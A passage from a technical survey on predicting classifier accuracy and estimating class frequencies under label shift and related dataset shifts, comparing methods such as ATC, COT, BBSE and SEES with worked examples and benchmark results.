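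Volpi and colleagues computed bootstrap intervals for O-LEAP and difference of confidence, using test samples of 500 items. Both methods' intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely. O-LEAP's intervals were narrower and missed the true accuracy more often, even though its predictions were usually closer. The bootstrap seems to have resampled only the test items. This would leave out the error from the labelled data and make the intervals too narrow, as happened in Tasche's simulations.

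Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware classifier accuracy prediction under prior probability shift*, propose three methods that predict a classifier's accuracy and give a measure of uncertainty for the prediction. Two are built on quantifiers and the third is Bayesian. All three were competitive with strong existing methods, and one often had the best balance between accurate predictions and good uncertainty intervals.

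### Predicting accuracy from confidence

Other methods predict accuracy from the classifier's confidence, without estimating q. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (Deng, Suh and colleagues, 2023) compares several of them.

Average confidence is the mean, over test examples, of the classifier's highest predicted probability. It equals accuracy if the classifier is confidence-calibrated on the test data. Difference of confidence estimates test accuracy as source accuracy minus the fall in average confidence from source to test data. This allows for a classifier that is overconfident by a fixed amount, but it assumes that accuracy falls by the same amount as confidence.

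Average thresholded confidence (ATC) chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of source items above it equals source accuracy. The predicted test accuracy is the share of test items above the same threshold. This assumes that the share above the threshold also matches accuracy on the test data.

Label shift breaks all three assumptions. Take the earlier classifier that was trained on a 90/10 mix of two overlapping bell curves, and suppose its probabilities are exactly right on source data. The methods would then predict:

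| Share of the originally rare class | True accuracy | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.7% | 94.5% | 95.6% |
| 10% (no shift) | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| 50% | 72.1% | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 51.3% | 79.6% | 70.1% |

The plain form of difference of confidence gives the same figures as average confidence here, because the classifier is calibrated on source data. All three methods get the direction of the change right but understate its size. The classifier's probabilities still reflect the training prior, so its confidence is too high when it assigns an item of the rare class to the common one. Weighting the source recalls by the true q would give the correct accuracy in every row.

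Difference of confidence probably came so close to LEAP in the experiments because Volpi and colleagues use a stronger form of it. They create validation samples with artificial shifts and fit a regression that predicts the change in accuracy from the change in average confidence. With two classes, both quantities change linearly with the share of positives, so a single slope fits every label shift, provided that average confidence differs between the classes. In the bell-curve example, accuracy changes by 3.1 points for each point of change in average confidence. This would explain why the method's errors stayed stable as two-class shifts grew. But the regression has to be trained on the right kind of shift, so this form also depends on the label shift assumption.

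With three classes, one slope is not enough to predict the fall in accuracy from the fall in average confidence. Suppose class 1 falls from 80% to 40% in the running example. If class 2 gains the whole difference, average confidence falls by 6.3 points and accuracy by 10. If class 3 gains it, average confidence falls by 7.6 points and accuracy by 18.

A more direct repair is to correct the probabilities for the new class mix, then average the corrected probability of the label the classifier originally chose. If q is right and the source probabilities are canonically calibrated, this average equals the true accuracy. Volpi and colleagues tested a similar method, using LaSCal for the recalibration, but on two-class data its errors grew as the shift increased.

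### How evenly the predictions are spread

When blur or noise makes images hard to recognise, a classifier often assigns most of them to a few classes. Deng and colleagues therefore measure how evenly predictions are spread across the classes, which they call dispersity, as well as how confident they are. Their main measure combines the two. They put the predicted probabilities into a matrix P with one row for each of the m test items and one column for each of the k classes, and compute

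‖P‖∗ / √(min(m, k) × m).

Here ‖P‖∗ is the nuclear norm of P, the sum of its singular values. If there are at least as many items as classes, the score is 1 when every prediction is certain and the classes receive equal numbers of items. It falls to 1/√k if every prediction is certain but they all go to one class, and to 1/k if the classifier gives every class the same probability for every item.

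Because the score is not itself an accuracy, Deng and colleagues fit a line relating it to accuracy on 95 artificially corrupted copies of a labelled test set. On ImageNet, the line explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on average, compared with 92% for ATC. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the figures were 99% and 73%.

These corrupted test sets had classes of roughly equal size, and the score depends on class balance. For a classifier that is always right and completely certain, the score is the sum of the square roots of the class frequencies, divided by √k. In the three-class running example, this score is 0.87 on the training mix of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and 0.998 on the test mix of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), although accuracy is 100% on both.

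Deng and colleagues tested this weakness by removing images from the corrupted ImageNet sets, so that class sizes fell exponentially from the most to the least common. The imbalance ratio is the size of the smallest class divided by that of the largest. The middle columns follow from the definitions:

| Imbalance ratio | Total variation from equal classes | Score of a perfect classifier | Result for the nuclear norm |
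|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.95 | Unreliable |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.97 | Unreliable |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.99 | Still reliable |

It also remained reliable at the milder ratios of 0.6 and 0.8, so a much smaller shift than the one in the running example is enough to cause problems.

Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, repeated the test with more measures. Measures of spread alone predicted accuracy poorly at every ratio. Average confidence and difference of confidence followed accuracy closely even at 0.1. This seems to contradict the bell-curve example, but imbalance changes accuracy only if the growing classes have a higher or lower recall than the shrinking ones. The 1,000 classes were shrunk without regard to how hard they are to recognise, so differences in recall probably averaged out, and most of the variation in accuracy came from the corruptions.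 The result shows that confidence can track accuracy when class sizes are uneven, but it is weak evidence that confidence can do so when the test set shifts towards classes the model recognises poorly.

The same paper ranks models on one unlabelled test set. On wildlife photographs with 182 classes of very unequal size, the entropy of the average prediction, which measures only how evenly the predictions are spread across classes, had a rank correlation of −0.42 with the models' macro-F1, so it tended to rank worse models higher. The correlation was 0.88 for the nuclear norm and 0.91 for average confidence.

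Deng and colleagues suggest comparing the spread of the predictions with the test class distribution q, when it is known, instead of with equal frequencies. They leave this to future work and mention estimating q as a possible extension. Under pure label shift, however, if q is known, accuracy can be predicted by weighting the source recalls by q.

### Three problems with one solution?

The methods in this section borrow heavily from quantification and calibration. Moreo proves that, for two classes, a perfect solution to calibration, quantification or accuracy prediction would solve the other two problems. The proof uses a hypothetical oracle for each: a calibrator that makes a classifier perfectly calibrated on any unlabelled set, a quantifier that returns the exact share of positives in any set, and a predictor that returns a classifier's exact accuracy on any set.

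We can find the share of positives by averaging the calibrator's probabilities. To find accuracy, we calibrate the predicted positives and the predicted negatives separately. The average probability among the predicted positives is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and one minus the average among the predicted negatives is the share of negative predictions that are correct.

We can calibrate a classifier by grouping items with the same score and replacing that score with the quantifier's estimate of the share of positives in the group. We can then predict accuracy as before.

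We can count positives by applying the accuracy predictor separately to the items predicted positive and those predicted negative. Suppose the pneumonia detector sees 100,000 patients in January and flags 5,000. If the predicted accuracy is 99.4% on the flagged patients, about 4,970 of them are ill. If it is 97.8% on the other 95,000, about 2,130 of those are ill too. The total is 7,100, or 7.1%. We can also use this method of counting positives to calibrate the classifier.

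These oracles are extremely powerful. Given a set containing one item, the quantifier would return that item's label, and the other two would reveal it just as easily. This makes it less surprising that each oracle can replace the others.

The proof doesn't show that a good but imperfect estimator for one problem will be good for another. Counting the predicted positives can give exactly the right total because false positives and missed positives cancel out, yet give badly wrong shares of positives within the predicted positives and negatives. Splitting the data also leaves fewer items in each group. If all the items in a group have the same score, a quantifier that works from scores cannot separate positives from negatives. Moreo's practical versions use a few broad bins of scores for this reason, and smooth the results.

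Moreo tested these conversions under label shift on ten two-class datasets with four types of classifier, using test samples of 250 items. The table gives the average rank of some of the 13 methods for estimating the share of positives, where a lower rank is better:

| Method | Designed for | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| KDEy | Quantification | 4.1 |
| Inversion with soft counts | Quantification | 4.5 |
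| EM with BCTS | Quantification | 4.6 |
| Difference of confidence | Accuracy prediction | 6.1 |
| LEAP | Accuracy prediction | 6.9 |
| ATC | Accuracy prediction | 7.6 |
| LaSCal | Calibration | 8.1 |
| Hard count | No shift | 9.0 |

The methods designed to estimate class frequencies clearly did so best. This version of LEAP uses KDEy internally, but converting its predicted accuracies back into class frequencies gave worse estimates than using KDEy directly, so the conversion itself loses information.

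The ranking was different for calibration, where EM with BCTS had the best average rank of 16 methods, at 5.5, followed by plain EM at 5.7 and a new method, DMCal, at 5.8. DMCal uses a quantifier to find the mix of the two classes' score histograms that best matches the test scores, then calculates the share of positives in each bin. LaSCal, the only existing calibration method in the comparison that was designed for label shift, came next at 7.1, but it had a clear advantage with naive Bayes, whose probabilities are often badly calibrated.

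Good calibration did not guarantee a good estimate of the share of positives. With logistic regression on the yeast dataset, LaSCal had the second-lowest calibration error of the 16 methods, but the average of its probabilities missed the true share by 16 percentage points, compared with 6 for KDEy. The calibration measure squares the gap between probability and frequency, so LaSCal's error of 0.011 looks small but corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 points. Averaging the probabilities does not remove these gaps if most of them are in the same direction.

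## What if the change in the data is not a pure label shift?

Suppose the training prior was (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and a classifier predicts the class mix (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) on new data. The total variation distance between the two is 0.40. If the classifier is perfect, the class proportions have shifted by that much, as in the running example.

Blurred images could produce the same predicted mix without any label shift. Suppose the true mix is still (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), but the classifier now mislabels half of the class 1 images. If it puts 15% of all images into class 2 by mistake and 25% into class 3, the predicted mix is again (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), but 40% of the predictions are wrong.

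The same departure from the training prior can therefore measure label shift, if the inputs within each class are unchanged, or prediction error, if the class frequencies are unchanged. In both cases it is usually an underestimate.

### Pseudo-label shift

Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, give the name pseudo-label shift to the distance between the predicted and the true class distribution on the test data. They define it as a transport cost, but show that it equals the total variation distance. It is therefore the lower limit on the error rate mentioned earlier:

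TV(predicted distribution, q) ≤ error rate.

The total variation distance between the predicted and true class shares is at most the share of items the classifier gets wrong. Items wrongly put into a class raise its predicted share, and items of that class put elsewhere lower it, so the gap between its predicted and true shares is at most the sum of these two kinds of mistake. Summed over all classes, the gaps are at most twice the share of wrong items, because each wrong item counts once for the class it was put in and once for its true class. Total variation is half the sum of the gaps, which gives the bound.

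The pseudo-label shift equals the error rate only if no class both gains and loses items by mistake. In the running example, the pseudo-label shift on the test data is 0.145 but the error rate is 0.26, because many of the mistakes cancel out. In the worst case, a classifier that labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat is always wrong, but its pseudo-label shift is zero if the two animals are equally common.

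Combining the bound with the triangle inequality gives a statement that holds however the data have changed:

departure from the training prior ≤ error rate + shift severity.

A departure of 0.40 can come entirely from a change in the class mix, as with the perfect classifier, entirely from prediction errors, as with the blurred images, or from both. Outside knowledge can narrow this down. If hospital records show that the class mix has moved by at most 0.05, a departure of 0.40 means that at least 35% of the predictions are wrong.

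### Confidence Optimal Transport

Lu and colleagues use the second reading to estimate a classifier's error rate. Their method, Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), assumes that the class frequencies have not changed. It assigns one label to each test item so that the labels occur in the proportions of the training prior. For each item, it computes one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the assigned label. The estimated error rate is the lowest average of these values that any such assignment can achieve.

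For example, suppose cats and dogs were equally common in training. Given ten new photographs, a classifier assigns eight of them a 0.9 probability of being a cat and two a 0.9 probability of being a dog. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 10%. COT assumes that the classes are still equally common, so it assigns only five cat labels, and three of the eight apparent cats get dog labels. Those three each add 0.9 to the estimated number of errors and the other seven each add 0.1, for an estimated error rate of 34%. This is a sensible warning if half of the animals are still cats, but a false alarm if eight of the ten are cats.

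Average confidence amounts to letting every item keep its top label, whatever class mix results. That choice always minimizes the estimated error, so COT never gives a lower estimate than average confidence. Lu and colleagues also prove that if the prior is unchanged, COT's estimate is at least half of the pseudo-label shift, even for a badly calibrated classifier. This is because a label other than an item's top one can have a probability of at most 0.5, so assigning it gives that item an estimated error of at least 0.5. Average confidence has no such lower bound, so a classifier that is always certain gets an estimated error rate of zero, however distorted its predicted class mix is.

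The running example shows what each assumption does to the estimate. As in the worked example of EM, let the classifier output only three sets of probabilities, one for each top prediction. The degraded camera described earlier gives the same predicted distribution as the label shift, with the class mix unchanged. The error rates are:

| | Label shift, same camera | Same class mix, degraded camera |
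|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 26% | 38% |
| Source recalls weighted by the corrected q | 26% | 26% |
| Average confidence | 18% | 18% |
| COT | 30% | 30% |

Each method gives the same estimate in both columns because the classifier's outputs are the same. Weighting the recalls gives an estimate that is exactly right for the label shift but 12 points too low for the bad camera. COT's estimate is too high for the label shift and too low for the bad camera.

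### How well COT works

Lu and colleagues tested COT on eleven image and text benchmarks. They calibrated each classifier with temperature scaling on source data, and also tried a thresholded version, COTT, which sets a threshold on the costs in the way that ATC sets one on confidence. These are some of the 2023 results, as the average gap between estimated and true error rates in percentage points:

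| Test data | Average confidence | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 9.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 10.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, newly collected images and sketches | 8.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Objects of unfamiliar subtypes (Nonliving-26) | 31.4 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Tumour images from other hospitals | 9.4 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| CivilComments | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

COT did better than average confidence on every dataset. COTT was usually better still, but it was three times as far off as average confidence on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a change in the class mix, which makes COTT overestimate the error. That cannot be the full explanation, because COT also assumes an unchanged class mix and was off by only 1.2 points. By the triangle inequality, a wrong prior can move COT's estimate by at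 most the severity of the shift, but this argument doesn't apply to COTT's threshold.

The choice of benchmarks favours COT because, as *RLSbench* points out, most standard benchmarks have little or no shift in class frequencies. Lu and colleagues argue that class frequencies stay close to the training prior in most natural shifts. This is true of the datasets they used, but it may not be true in real use.

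Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) later found the same pattern in a very different setting. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, they applied the same formula to radar used to detect ships and buoys among echoes from the sea. Using 71 recordings made over three days in changing sea conditions, they trained each of eight detectors on one recording and estimated its error rate on the other 70. To stop the many easy recordings from dominating, they first averaged the gaps between estimated and true error rates within bands of true error rate.

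With two classes, average confidence was off by 32 percentage points, the COT formula by 3.8 and its thresholded version by 2.2. With five classes, the figures were 38, 9.5 and 6.2. The confidence-based methods did worst on the recordings where the detector made the most mistakes, because its confidence stayed high even when rough seas caused errors.

Zang and colleagues assume that class proportions stay roughly the same and that changes in the sea's echoes cause the errors. This is plausible over three days at one site. But under the same assumption, an increase in shipping traffic would be mistaken for a failing detector.

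### What unlabelled data cannot settle

More unlabelled data would not help to choose between the two columns of the running example, because the predicted distribution is the same in both and more data would only make the estimate of it more precise. Inspecting the images might help, since a degraded camera leaves traces in them, but even complete knowledge of the test inputs is not always enough.

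Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove this for prediction sets, the lists of possible labels described earlier. The sets should include the right label for a fixed share of the items in every class, say 90%, and be no longer than necessary. A method includes a class in an item's set if the item's fit to that class meets a threshold, and each class needs its own.

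Suppose the test inputs fall into two groups, and class 3 fits the inputs in group B well but those in group A badly. If all class 3 items are in group B, a strict threshold is enough. If many of them are in group A, the threshold has to be looser. The labelled source data and the test inputs are identical in the two cases, so a method without test labels must behave the same way in both. If it covers class 3 in the second case, it adds unnecessary labels in the first. Han and colleagues show that this also holds for randomised methods.

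The result concerns only useful guarantees, because a method can always be safe by listing every label for every item. It also allows the data to change in any way. Han and colleagues stress that it does not rule out label-free guarantees under label shift or covariate shift, because those assumptions exclude some of the possible worlds in advance. The assumption then provides all the information that separates the remaining worlds.

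The alternative is to label some test items, and even a modest number can help a lot. With three classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, Han and colleagues' procedure requires at least 46 labelled test items per class to give any finite threshold. Accurate thresholds require more, and halving the permitted error takes about four times as many labels. Rare classes add to the labelling work, because a team that labels items at random must label many common ones to find enough rare ones.

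### Checking the label shift assumption

Label shift does have a consequence that we can test without labels. If only the class frequencies have changed, the test inputs should look like source inputs in which each item counts according to the importance weight of its class:

q(x) = Σᵧ wᵧ p(x, y).

An analyst can check whether the change is a pure label shift by estimating the weights, for instance with the BBSE method of Lipton and colleagues, and applying them to the labelled source items. The analyst can then compare the reweighted source data with the test data on other features, such as image sharpness, patient age or the internal activations of a neural network. The detection tests described earlier work for this comparison if they allow for weights. They should also account for error in the estimated weights, for example by repeating the whole procedure on bootstrap samples.

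With the degraded camera, BBSE would return the weights (0.5, 2, 6). The reweighted source data would be sharp images, 30% of them from class 3. The test images are blurred, so a simple measure of sharpness would reveal the problem.

The classifier's scores can help detect a change that is not a pure label shift. Suppose a two-class classifier gives middling scores to 30% of positives and 20% of negatives in the source data. Under pure label shift, between 20% and 30% of test items must get middling scores, whatever the new class mix. If half of them do, something besides the class mix has changed. The predicted class shares can't be used for this check, because BBSE picks the weights that reproduce them.

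Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because it shows only that some label shift could have produced the test inputs. A different kind of change might explain them just as well. In the earlier cough example, if 45% of patients now cough, a label shift to 50% pneumonia fits the data exactly, but so does a covariate shift with only about 0.4% pneumonia. With one yes-or-no input and two classes, the check passes whenever between 10% and 80% of patients cough.

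We can also miss a change by comparing predictions and features separately. In the age example from Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, the overall disease rate and the age mix both stay the same, so separate comparisons of predictions and ages seem to show no change. If the classifier is accurate, comparing them jointly shows that the share of people who are both over 40 and predicted to be ill has risen from 20% to 25%.

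The check can also fail when the estimate of q is fine, as when the scanner tint changes the images but not the predictions. A failed check is a reason to look for the cause, but it doesn't measure how wrong the severity estimate is.

Correcting for label shift when the real cause is covariate shift may drastically worsen a model's calibration and clinical performance, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024). The paper proposes a framework that classifies detected changes in medical images as prevalence shift, covariate shift or a mixture of the two.

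### Changed labelling practice

Some changes affect the labels but not the inputs. Two hospitals may see the same patients and take the same X-rays, but only one labels borderline cases as diseased. *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (Ianatchkova, 2026) defines annotation shift as a change in how people turn the same underlying condition into a label. In the recorded labels, it can look just like a change in prevalence. But because the inputs don't change, the classifier's predictions don't either, and the estimated severity is zero. The reweighting check also passes, with every weight equal to 1.

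Zero is the right answer if we want to know whether patients have become sicker by the original standard, but not if we want to predict how often the new hospital's doctors will record the disease or how often the classifier will agree with them.

Ianatchkova tested several diagnostics on hip X-rays graded for osteoarthritis. One experiment lowered the cut-off for a positive label from grade 2 to grade 1 without changing the images. A second kept the original cut-off but removed 80% of the grade 0 images, which created a real change in prevalence. The two changes gave similar shares of positive labels. A classifier trained to tell the original images from the changed set was 51% accurate in the first experiment and 53% in the second, compared with about 50% for guessing, so it barely detected even the real change in prevalence. It was 100% accurate when Ianatchkova instead blurred the images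 and lowered their contrast.

A better clue came from training a model on each dataset and testing it on the other. If one hospital has a lower cut-off, its model should give too many positive labels by the other hospital's standard, and the other hospital's model should give too few by the first's. This pattern was very clear in simulated data but weaker on the X-rays, where even the original model gave too many positives on its own test data. The method needs labels from both hospitals and works only for changes that move a cut-off up or down. Ianatchkova presents the result as a way to compare explanations, not as proof of any of them.

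### Sparse joint shift

If pure label shift is too strict an assumption, a weaker one may still be enough to recover q. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose sparse joint shift. It lets the class and a few features change together in any way, as long as the other features keep their distribution for each combination of class and shifted features. In symbols, if S is the small set of shifted features,

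q(other features | S, y) = p(other features | S, y).

If S is empty, this is ordinary label shift. Covariate shift that involves only a few features is another special case. The age example fits too, with age as the shifted feature, provided that sick people of the same age still have the same symptoms. Each importance weight depends on both class and age, so there is one weight for older sick people and another for younger ones.

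The shifted features don't have to be specified in advance. Chen and colleagues prove that the test inputs determine both the shifted features and the new class frequencies if the remaining features separate the classes well enough. This condition is similar to requiring an invertible confusion matrix. The shift must therefore be sparse, because some features have to stay stable to make the changes in the others identifiable. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) derives a related condition, which fails if the shifted features contain all the information about the class.

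SEES, a method by Chen and colleagues, looks for weights that depend on only a few features and make the source data match the test data. In a case study with real COVID-19 test records, they raised the positive rate from 40% to 50% among younger people and from 40% to 80% among older people. This changed the model's accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. SEES correctly identified age as the shifted feature and estimated a change of 16.7 points. BBSE, which assumes label shift, estimated 26.3 points, and KLIEP, a method for covariate shift, estimated 1.6.

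That shift was made to fit the assumption, so the tests on natural shifts are more informative. Chen and colleagues trained models on census data from one US state or year and estimated the change in accuracy on another. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points for the two versions of SEES, one for continuous and one for discrete features:

| Task | SEES, continuous | SEES, discrete | BBSE | KLIEP |
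|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, between states | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, between states | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Health insurance, between years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The continuous version of SEES was the most accurate on all three tasks, but the discrete version was no better than BBSE on insurance. Because of its extra flexibility, SEES did slightly worse than BBSE under pure label shift, and its errors tended to grow as more features shifted. It is also meant for tables with meaningful columns rather than images, since blurring a photograph changes thousands of pixels at once and so is not a sparse shift.

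### Relaxed label shift

For images and text, a more natural way to weaken the assumption is relaxed label shift, which lets the inputs within each class change by up to a small distance ε. *RLSbench* illustrates the need for this with COVID-19, where treatments, the ages of infected people and the virus itself changed along with infection rates.

If we measure ε in total variation, the predictions within each class can move by at most ε, and so can the overall predicted distribution. Inverting the confusion matrix magnifies this error, by a factor of at most 2.2 for the running classifier. With ε = 0.05, the corrected estimate of q could therefore be off by up to 0.11. An estimated severity of 0.40 would mean a true severity between 0.29 and 0.51, before any sampling noise, and more data would not narrow this range. However, ε is unknown, and *RLSbench* notes that finite samples make it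 hard to verify that ε is small.

Their benchmark therefore measures what happens in practice, using 14 datasets of images, text and tables. In each dataset, the source and test data differ naturally, for example because they come from different hospitals, years or drawing styles. The researchers also randomly changed the test class mix at several levels of severity, which gave 560 pairs of source and test sets. They trained more than 30,000 models.

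The first tests covered popular domain adaptation methods, which use unlabelled test data to adjust a model to new conditions. These methods often helped when the class mix was stable, but under the most severe label shifts, nearly all of them did worse on average than a model trained on source data alone. Many of them try to make source and test data look alike, which is the wrong goal if class frequencies differ between the two.

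Two simple additions largely fixed this. During training, the researchers balanced the classes in the source data and used the model's own predictions to roughly balance the test data too. After training, they estimated q, usually with RLLS, and corrected the model's probabilities for it. The additions often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large shifts, and changed it by less than half a point when there was no label shift.

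Adapting the model also improved the estimates of q for images, and for tables when the shift was severe, but not for text. This makes sense if adaptation brings the model's error rates on the test data closer to those on the source data, since the correction assumes the two are equal. The researchers also found that how well the estimators worked depended on how the inputs within each class had changed, and that nobody had yet described this dependence mathematically.

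When those changes are large, the estimators can lose most of their value. Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer*, transferred cell-type labels from one laboratory technique to another, which measures cells in intact tissue instead of separating them first. They also transferred labels between pictures of everyday objects in different styles. Like COT, their method hands out labels in fixed proportions, so it needs an estimate of the class mix. The table shows the share of items that received the right label:

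| Class mix used | Cells | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|
| Source frequencies | 39% | 44% |
| EM estimate | 41% | 51% |
| BBSE estimate | 45% | 49% |
| RLLS estimate | 45% | 49% |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate | 62% | 52% |
| True test frequencies | 72% | 61% |

The three label shift estimators achieved 29% to 43% of the possible gain on everyday objects, but only 5% to 18% on cells, where the measurement process had changed. An estimate based on each cell's nearest neighbours in the source data achieved 69%, although it has no guarantee under label shift.
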